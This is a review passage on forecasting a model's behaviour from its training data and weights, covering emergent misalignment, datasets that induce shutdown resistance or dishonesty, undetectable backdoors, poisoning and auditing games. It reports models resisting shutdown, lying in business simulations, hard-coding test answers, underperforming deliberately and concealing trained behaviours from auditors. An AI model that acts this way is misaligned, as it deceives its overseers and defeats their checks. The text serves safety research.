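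Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary learning, in which training on some examples changes a model's answers most on prompts that the model represents in a similar way. They tested this on 12 combinations of a model and a dataset. Besides insecure code, the datasets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activations for 822 test prompts and measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt:

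distance = 1 − cos(test prompt, average training prompt)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that the effect depends on the data, but it overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues computed the correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and they report the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. In a separate test, they added random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning largely unchanged. Even so, the range of harmfulness scores for the same question averaged 52 to 74 points, and distance did not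 reliably predict which versions would be worse. The method also needs the model's activations, so a person could not do it by reading alone.

The evidence against a single misalignment direction is fairly strong. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent.

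The case against personas is weaker. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models that they had only prompted to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma, and Olmo's correlation was almost the same whether it was fine-tuned or prompted. The results count against a complete switch to an evil character, but they are compatible with a persona that comes out more strongly in situations resembling its training.

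The most useful finding for someone reading training data is that its format can affect how misaligned the model becomes. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small computer functions, and insecure code as answers to people asking for advice, without changing the content. They also changed the format of a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. Every change of format reduced misalignment, by 52.5 per cent on average. A reader who looked only at how harmful the content was would have expected no difference.

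*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of a difference in response length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly increased as the model's loss on the training data fell. How strongly a file affects a model can therefore depend on how thoroughly the developer trains on it, which a reader cannot tell from the examples.

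### Effects that depend on earlier data

Reading the fine-tuning data alone may also not be enough to predict a model's behaviour, because the data's effect can depend on what the model learned before. Hahm and colleagues invented a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They trained models on 1,000 documents about Ducky, mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned them on answers that explained science in the rubber-duck style and never mentioned friendship.

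The models began urging users to let their friendships fade only after receiving both the documents and the fine-tuning. Across two models and three invented characters, the behaviour that the fine-tuning had not taught appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of test answers. It appeared in at most 10 per cent when the fine-tuning taught a similar trait that the documents had not described, such as explaining science in the style of Mickey Mouse.

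These links can also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of test answers, although no document had connected whisky with rubber ducks. A reader who checked each document separately could therefore miss the connection.

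The experiment shows that such links can form, but it used artificial documents that repeated the same pairing many times. Real training text may rarely contain pairings this consistent. The experiment also tested each behaviour with only ten questions.

### Business training at Anthropic

A side effect of this kind has also occurred in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

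The disclosure comes in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not show the misaligned behaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown there, but it was less successful, falling for scams more often and negotiating worse deals with other agents. Anthropic is now working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty.

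Ye and colleagues say that a dataset caused the dishonesty and that it was found after deployment. Anthropic mentions only "training" and does not say when it discovered the problem or how large the effect was. Anthropic also made other changes between the two models, so comparing their behaviour cannot isolate the effect of this change. In hindsight, the connection is easier to see than the one between bird names and the nineteenth century, since a hard bargainer may gain from bluffing. But Anthropic had full access to this training material and still released a model trained on it.

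### A search for misleading data

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, which they had built by hand or found by accident. Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search and collected 6,575. Each contains about 150 questions and answers and looks more or less like ordinary post-training data, but training on it makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours. These include dangerous behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm, treating drink-driving as normal, threatening the user or resisting shutdown, and odd ones, such as siding with aliens against humanity.

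The largest group of datasets came from an evolutionary search. A language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turned them into examples. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each dataset and measured the target behaviour, while other models judged how natural the data looked and how well hidden its effect was. The search kept the best descriptions, made small changes to them and repeated the process for 40 rounds. The search took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs, and 2,235 of the resulting datasets reached the final collection.

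The rest came mostly from subliminal methods and from a model trained to rewrite real answers. A dataset entered the collection only if it raised the behaviour above the range expected of the original model. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used in the search, judged this from the fine-tuned model's answers, at least three of which had to show the behaviour.

One of these datasets contains friendly answers about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain addition to a child. After fine-tuning on it, 27 of the model's 80 test answers showed at least a hint of approval for drinking and driving, and the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the whole dataset and tried to pick the resulting behaviour from a list of the eight, and all three chose wrongly. Someone who already knows the result might see a clue in the breezy reassurance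 of some of the cooking answers.

### How well people and models guessed

Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets. They recruited 25 people, most at PhD level, and excluded four who failed to recognise a dataset that openly displayed its behaviour. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions, each time choosing from the eight behaviours. They saw ten examples and could then open the rest, which they did in 35 per cent of trials. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

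At first, only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct. But Ye and colleagues later found that every dataset in the study caused at least one other behaviour as well, so they decided to accept any behaviour that the dataset really caused. This also made it much easier to be right by guessing:

| | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
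| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance on either measure, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better. The stricter figures are the better guide to the model's skill because, when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which 43 of the 64 datasets did. Someone who gave this answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 67 per cent on the easier measure, more than the researchers did.

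A developer would face a harder task than the multiple-choice test, with no list of eight options and no assurance that a side effect exists. Ye and colleagues tested something closer to this by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to read each dataset in the collection and name up to four behaviours it might cause. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19 per cent of the datasets and partly matched it for 37 per cent. The match was weak at best for another 25 per cent, and there was none for the remaining 19 per cent. More expensive models weren't consistently better at predicting behaviour from the data. In the multiple-choice test, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6 did best on the datasets made by rewriting real answers.

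### What the collection can and cannot establish

The search deliberately favoured datasets that readers would misjudge, so they are not a fair sample of ordinary training data. They are also artificial and tiny by commercial standards, and their effects are often small. A dataset about stew, printers and architecture, for example, led to encouragement of self-harm in only 5 of 80 test answers. The results show that competent readers can miss a side effect, but not how often they do so with ordinary data.

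Some effects also failed to recur when Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, which had a stricter entry rule. Only 66 per cent of the datasets passed that rule again, although 75 per cent still raised the behaviour above the original model's normal range. Most of those that failed had shown weak effects the first time. Some of what a reader failed to predict may therefore have been chance variation in training, like the differences between random seeds described earlier.

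Ye and colleagues introduced the stricter rule after finding that fine-tuning on ordinary examples pushed some behaviours above the original threshold. Some of the 6,575 datasets may therefore have an effect that almost any fine-tuning would produce.

Most of the effects carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models, from two families and with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the datasets. For 72 per cent of the datasets, the behaviour increased in all five. This suggests that the side effects come largely from the data, so trying to predict them from the data would be reasonable. But when none of the three GPT-5.6 models had identified a dataset's effect, the effect transferred to all five models in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent when the GPT-5.6 models had predicted it correctly. The effects that are hardest to see seem to depend more on the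 particular model.

### Too much to read

The researchers in the study had only 150 examples to look at. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models, assuming a token is about three-quarters of a word. People can therefore read only a sample, along with descriptions of where the text came from. These can show which languages and topics are common, but the sample will probably miss a small group of unusual examples.

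A small group of training examples can change a model's behaviour even if each example is ordinary. To build a dataset for each of the eight behaviours, Ye and colleagues started with 50,000 real examples from the Tülu 3 data and removed any that contained words related to the behaviour. For each remaining example, they measured how much more likely a model was to give the recorded answer when told to adopt the behaviour, and they kept the 150 with the largest increase. Four of the eight datasets had the intended effect on the small model. Nobody had written the examples to cause it, and a reviewer checking them one at a time would have had no reason to object.

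In this test the 150 examples were the model's entire fine-tuning set. Their effect might be much weaker or disappear if they were mixed with a million others. But research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data, has found that a small number of these examples can change a model's behaviour and that filters can fail to remove them.

Language models can read far more than people can, and GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better at the task. A developer could have such a model read an entire post-training collection in batches. The model might miss effects that come from many slight tendencies across the collection, or from a link between documents in different batches, as with Ducky and the whisky.

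## Calculating the effect of training data before training

A tendency too slight to notice in one training example may still be measurable in the average of thousands. Several recent methods look for such tendencies in a model's activations. They run the model over the data without training on it, so a developer could check a dataset for side effects before using it.

### Adding the data to the model's activations

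Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, named this forecasting task Data2Behavior and proposed a simple method for it. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. They ran a model over the n examples in a dataset, recorded the hidden state hᵢ at the last token of each example, and averaged the results for each layer:

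h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

They then asked the same model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. While it answered, they added the average to the activations a at each layer:

new a = a + α · h

The coefficient α sets how strongly the data influences the answers, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. If the model now names pandas in a quarter of its answers, the forecast is that a model fine-tuned on the data would do so too.

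Averaging should largely cancel out what is specific to each example, such as a particular list of numbers, and leave what the examples share. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this in two models. Hidden states from data made to teach a love of New York gave the city's name a higher probability than hidden states from ordinary data. The gap was close to zero at the first few tokens of an example and grew later.

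For the main test, they used subliminal learning. The training answers came from models with instructions to love pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and people and language models had removed anything that seemed related. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters:

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
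| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise of 12.6 percentage points, but the actual rise was 89. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected a mild preference but got a model that named Reagan almost every time. The New York forecast was off by about 80 points and in the wrong direction.

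The control data helps explain the New York result. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with no hidden preference, cut the model's preference for New York even further, to 0.8 per cent. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on short answers of this kind, an effect the method didn't reproduce. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an anomaly and leave it for future work.

### How much the coefficient matters

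Nobody knows the right value of α before training. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and used the best result as their prediction. In their appendix, they say they chose the largest value at which the model showed as much of the trait as possible while still writing coherently. This weakens their claim to have predicted anything, since a forecaster should make such choices before seeing the results.

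A separate experiment with the Reagan data shows how sensitive the forecast is to the coefficient α. With 32 examples, the forecast was 18.8 per cent at α = 1, 21.4 per cent at α = 2 and 3.2 per cent at α = 3, where the model had started to produce nonsense. No coefficient tested gave a forecast close to 98.4 per cent. But subtracting the average instead of adding it reduced the preference to 4.4 per cent at α = −1, so the average seems to contain information about the direction of the change.

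If the rule was to keep the highest coherent rate, the method could never have predicted the fall in New York's popularity. The range of coefficients includes zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate can't be below the starting one. Wang and colleagues also recorded a forecast as zero whenever it differed from the starting rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. All four forecasts for the ordinary data appear as zero for this reason, so readers can't see how close that data came to causing a false alarm. A stricter test would choose the coefficient and the threshold using some datasets, then apply the same values to new ones.

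The safety results are also mixed. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 per cent of prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised this to 44.85 per cent, compared with a forecast of 52.10. Fine-tuning on instructions that did discuss safety raised it to 41.85 per cent, compared with a forecast of 47.25. The method identified the riskier dataset but overestimated both increases. For the instructions about safety, subtracting the average raised the rate to 48 per cent, slightly more than the 47.25 per cent from adding it. Some of the predicted increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the data contains.

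The method is faster than fine-tuning. The panda forecast took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning still took only 42 minutes, so a developer with a dataset this small could train on it and test the result. The time saved would matter more for large post-training collections, where the method is untested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be harder to use there, because every example in their biased datasets carried the bias, while a real collection would mix such examples with ordinary ones.

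### Measuring data against a named trait

Persona vectors start from a trait, such as flattery, and measure how far the data leans towards it. To build one, a researcher collects prompts that each have one answer showing the trait and one showing its opposite. The model processes both sets, and the vector is the difference between its average activations:

v = average(trait answers) − average(opposite answers)

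Each layer gives a different vector. The usual choice is the one that changes the model's behaviour most when added to its activations.

A developer can then screen a dataset by projecting it onto the vector, which means measuring how far its activations lie in that direction. A useful baseline is the set of answers the model would have written itself to the same prompts:

score = (average(training answers) − average(model's own answers)) · v / |v|

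If the score for flattery is positive, the training answers are more flattering than the model's own, so fine-tuning will probably make the model more flattering. The comparison with the model's own answers matters because even fairly blunt training answers could make a very blunt model more flattering. The calculation also works for single examples, so a developer could use it to find the ones to remove.

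This only works if the vector captures every form of the trait. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, the misalignment directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, so a vector built from one could miss the other.

### How training on one value changes others

Developers usually train a model towards several values at once, and these can interact badly. For example, training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors like these can predict such interactions. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and fine-tuned four open-weight models on one value at a time. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios in which two values called for different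 actions.

If a is how strongly a model followed some other value before fine-tuning, and a′ is the same measure afterwards, the effect on that value is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if it rose, or (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a G of 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. Liu and colleagues calculated G for 49 training values and all 66 test values, then checked whether pairs of values with similar vectors also had higher scores.

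The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing the values' written definitions reached only 0.05, and comparing the text of example answers fell between the two. Comparing the wording of principles in a published charter, like the one for Apertus, would therefore reveal almost nothing about how training on one principle affects another.

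A correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation in rank. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and training effects are not. For example, training on honesty might change a model's kindness more than training on kindness changes its honesty.

The forecasts also relied on vectors made from generic examples of each value and did not use the actual fine-tuning data. They can predict the side effects of a value that a developer intends to teach, but they would miss an accidental pattern in the data, such as unusually formal prompts in a coding dataset.

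In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. They inserted a message that contradicted the values and checked whether the model returned to those values afterwards. Models returned more often when the values in their set had more similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. These similarities were also much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so an outsider might be able to use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. However, the study covered only two model families and no model above 32 billion parameters.

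### Finding behaviours that nobody has listed

Forecasting how training will affect a specific topic or trait, such as pandas or honesty, requires someone to think of it first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder to look for differences between preferred and rejected answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. They ran it on pairs of answers and used statistical tests to find the features that differed most between the preferred and rejected ones. This produces a list of what the data might teach, which a developer can read before training.

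Their formula for an idealised form of preference training shows why these differences matter:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. An answer whose reward is higher by β becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others. If people tended to prefer flattering answers, the reward partly measures flattery, and training makes flattering answers more likely. An answer that the model would almost never have given before training stays rare unless its reward is very large.

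Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards. They also found that changing the answers to 5 per cent of the prompts in two stages of post-training was enough to teach an 8-billion-parameter model traits such as overconfidence. The autoencoder's features are only hypotheses about what a model will learn, and a developer would have to train and test a model to confirm them.

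### Combining a reader's judgement with past results

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't need activations, so it also works on closed models that customers can fine-tune. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. For each combination, the forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning would increase the misbehaviour significantly, and by more than harmless fine-tuning usually did.

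Their system starts with GPT-5, which reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another model uses the report to score how strongly the data encourages each misbehaviour. A logistic regression, fitted to results from 12 weaker models, then combines four numbers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96r + 2.40B − 0.50c − 0.19m

where p is the forecast probability, r is how often this misbehaviour increased in past runs, c is the dataset's score for it, B is the dataset's highest score for any misbehaviour, and m is how often the model misbehaved this way before fine-tuning. Each is in standard deviations from its average. With everything at its average, the forecast is 12 per cent. Raising both B and c by one standard deviation takes it to 48 per cent. The negative weight on c is an artefact of its close relationship with B, and removing c from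 the formula makes no real difference.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the five most capable models, using datasets that were not used to fit the formula. The misbehaviour increased in 95 of the 426 test cases. Given one case with an increase and one without, the system assigned the higher probability to the case with the increase about 80 per cent of the time. The best frontier model that read the data and gave a probability did so 65 per cent of the time, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers as the system, it reached 78.5 per cent, although its probabilities were much less accurate. The frontier models' main weakness therefore seems to be a lack of knowledge about how often each misbehaviour usually increases, more than an inability to read the data.

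Much of the system's success comes from that background knowledge. A version without access to the dataset still scored about 74 per cent. But a developer choosing between two datasets needs forecasts based on the data itself, because past frequencies alone would give the same forecast of a given misbehaviour for both. Most of the system's inputs also contain no information about the model being trained, so it mainly measures how risky a dataset is in general.

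The flawed examples were also easier to recognise than those Ye and colleagues collected. In one dataset, the assistant praised bad business ideas, and in another it gave deliberately shallow coding help. GPT-5 had checked that each flaw was identifiable, so the results don't show that the system would work on number sequences or friendly cooking advice.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove examples from a real collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually chose fewer misaligned answers in the multiple-choice test, but in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was within the margin of error. Forecasts that predict the test answers well may therefore predict behaviour in use poorly.

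### Tracing behaviour back to its examples

Attribution means working out which training examples caused a model's output. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how an output would change if one example had counted slightly more or less in training. The calculation uses the trained model's weights, so it can't forecast that model's behaviour before training. It could still help a developer decide which examples to remove before training again.

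Datamodels, introduced by Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, come closer to forecasting. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of a pool of examples and records how each one responds to a fixed test question. A regression then finds a weight for every example:

f(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in subset S

f(S) is the result of training on subset S, such as the probability of a particular answer. If example 7 has a weight of 0.03, including it should raise that probability by about three percentage points. The fitted formula can predict the result of training on a subset nobody has tried, but it has no weights for examples outside the pool.

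The linear form also assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the training data. That assumption fails in cases like the rubber-duck experiment by Hahm and colleagues, because a sum of separate effects can't represent a behaviour that needs both the documents and the fine-tuning.

### What an outside reader would need

| Method | Access to models | Data | Must someone name the behaviour first? |
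|---|---|---|---|
| Data2Behavior | weights before fine-tuning | fine-tuning examples | yes |
| Persona-vector screening | weights before fine-tuning | fine-tuning examples | yes |
| Value representations | weights before fine-tuning, or possibly those of a similar model | example answers for each value | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | weights and a matching autoencoder | preference pairs | no |
| Alignment forecasting | answers from the model before fine-tuning, and past results from other models | fine-tuning examples | yes |
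| Influence functions | weights after training | training examples | yes |
| Datamodels | many trained models | the whole pool of examples | yes |

The weights before fine-tuning matter partly because they reflect everything the model learned earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, and a weaker effect remained after post-training. A forecaster who has the starting weights can measure such effects without the original text.

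Forecasts also need to cover more than a short list of behaviours. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two open-weight models on tasks that were not necessarily harmful often made them riskier. The size and even the direction of the change varied between models and between kinds of misbehaviour, so a forecast that flattery won't increase would be little help in predicting deception.

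Few outsiders have all of these materials. Those who do usually have the finished model too, as with a fully open release, and can test its behaviour directly. The forecasts are therefore most useful to developers who are still choosing their data. They could also help outside auditors if developers published their training data but not their weights, as they would under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Chen and colleagues mention.

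## What inspecting code and weights can establish

A model's code and weights determine its output for any given input, apart from the random draws in sampling. Computer scientists have found several limits on using this information to prove that a model will never do a particular harmful thing. Each limit holds only under certain conditions, which people often leave out when they apply it to AI.

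### Rice's theorem and finite models

The most often cited result is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It concerns what a program does, such as returning the square of any number, rather than features of its code, such as having fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a given behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program squares numbers. You could then find out whether a program A ever stops running by writing a new program that first runs A and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares numbers if and only if A stops, so the checker would also determine whether A stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

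Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model meets a non-trivial alignment requirement. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but doesn't stop anyone from settling the question for a particular one. Programmers often do so by writing code in a restricted form that makes checking possible. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend designing AI systems that are certain to stop after a finite number of steps.

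A released language model's weights take up a finite number of bits, its context window limits the length of the input, and its operator can limit the length of the output. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and a computer could in principle run the model on every one and calculate the probability of every output. In practice there are far too many inputs to do this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

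A cleverer algorithm might not need to try every input. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. They used a simple version of the problem, in which the transformer accepts or rejects each text and the question is whether it accepts any text at all. Many safety questions have this form. For example, to verify that a model never approves a malformed request, one can check whether it approves any.

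Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always determine whether an idealised transformer with no limit on input length has an input that makes it behave badly. If inputs have a maximum length, an algorithm exists, but the problem is NP-complete relative to that length. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed bad input, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one or shows that there is none. If the transformer instead stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, an algorithm also exists, but it can take exponential time or longer.

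Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, constructed especially hard cases for inspection. In a simplified type of transformer, a modest increase in the network's size can square the length of the shortest text that the network accepts. Such texts quickly become too long for any context window, so these cases matter little for a released model.

These are all worst-case results. They show that some transformers are extremely hard to check, but the one a developer has trained may be easier. They also apply only to methods that always give a correct answer, so a method that sometimes gives no answer could still be useful.

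*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the broadest claim, that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. It accepts that whether a system is safe is decidable for one fixed, finite system, although the computation may be infeasible. The question becomes undecidable when the algorithm has to cover every possible finite system, or a system that keeps rewriting itself. A published set of weights does not rewrite itself, so the claim is more relevant to future systems that do.

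### Planted behaviours that nobody can find

A malicious developer could make a model hard to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision. A customer who pays the company could then get any loan approved by slightly changing the application, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount.

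Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about whether the bank could discover this. The first covers ordinary testing of any classifier. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as does much of internet security. It doesn't settle whether someone who inspected the weights would notice the backdoor.

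The second result covers inspection, but only for two simple types of model: those using a technique called random Fourier features, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Even someone with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training can't feasibly tell whether such a model contains a backdoor. For the first type, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

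In this second case, the malicious company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing the data, code and random seed would therefore not be enough to rule out a backdoor. The bank would also need to know that the company had not chosen the random numbers, which the bank could ensure by supplying them itself. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this second result for language models. The result also concerns deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show that accidental side effects of training are equally hard to find.

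In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can install a backdoor only through the labels of a model's training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If training on 1,000 such examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

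Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and someone inspecting a new model may not know that it has any. The result therefore applies to reconstructing a known backdoor and doesn't show that anyone can detect a hidden one. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

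### Predicting an answer from activations

Researchers who have a large model's weights can't prove much about it, so they usually run it on some inputs and study its activations. One of their simplest tools is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used probes to predict, before a model wrote its first token, what it would do.

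They ran Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on many prompts and recorded the activations at the last token of each one. They also recorded what the model eventually did, such as whether it refused, and trained a probe to predict this. The probe made a prediction only if its confidence was above a threshold q. They set q on separate prompts, as the lowest value for which

(correct predictions with confidence ≥ q) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

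For 83 per cent of a set of harmless and malicious requests, the probe was confident enough to predict whether the model would refuse. This fell to 44 and 15 per cent on two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. Its predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

Other behaviours were harder to predict. A probe for whether the model would follow a required data format made no predictions on one of three datasets. The probes could not predict whether an answer would be wrong, and were slightly less accurate when the model wrote more. They often needed fewer than a thousand training examples, but a developer must still know which behaviour to look for and have already seen the model do it.

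The sparse autoencoders described earlier don't need labelled examples, so they can suggest behaviours that nobody has named. A researcher who also has the weights from before fine-tuning can run both versions of the model on the same text and compare the activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues in which a language model used such comparisons to infer the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did.

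### Searching for a behaviour implanted on purpose

Researchers use auditing games to test whether inspection finds hidden behaviours. They train an unusual behaviour into a model, and a team that hasn't been told about it tries to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two such experiments. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, ordinary prompting was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These games are hard to repeat because a team can't search again once it knows the answer.

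Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. They made the models from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 by teaching each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

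At first, the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained half of them to imitate answers that revealed nothing. The other half received stricter training, which also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. These are some of the success rates:

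| Access | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose openings were supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote varied prompts and collected the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools black-box because they don't use activations. But an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user supply raw text without the conversation template, so outsiders may need the weights to use some of them.

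Tools that read or change activations helped with only one of the four groups of models. This was the average effect of five such tools, compared with chat alone:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | imitation only | less than 1 point |
| Documents | with penalties | −3.5 points |
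| Conversations | with penalties | −3.8 points |

More access sometimes made the investigator perform worse because it followed misleading evidence. For example, when it altered activations to make a model more honest, the model often reported faults it didn't have. The investigator also sometimes failed to use helpful evidence. One model wrote programs that passed tests because the expected answers were written into the code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about code and missed the behaviour.

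Inspection sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents, with imitation training only, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 when it could supply the openings of the model's answers.

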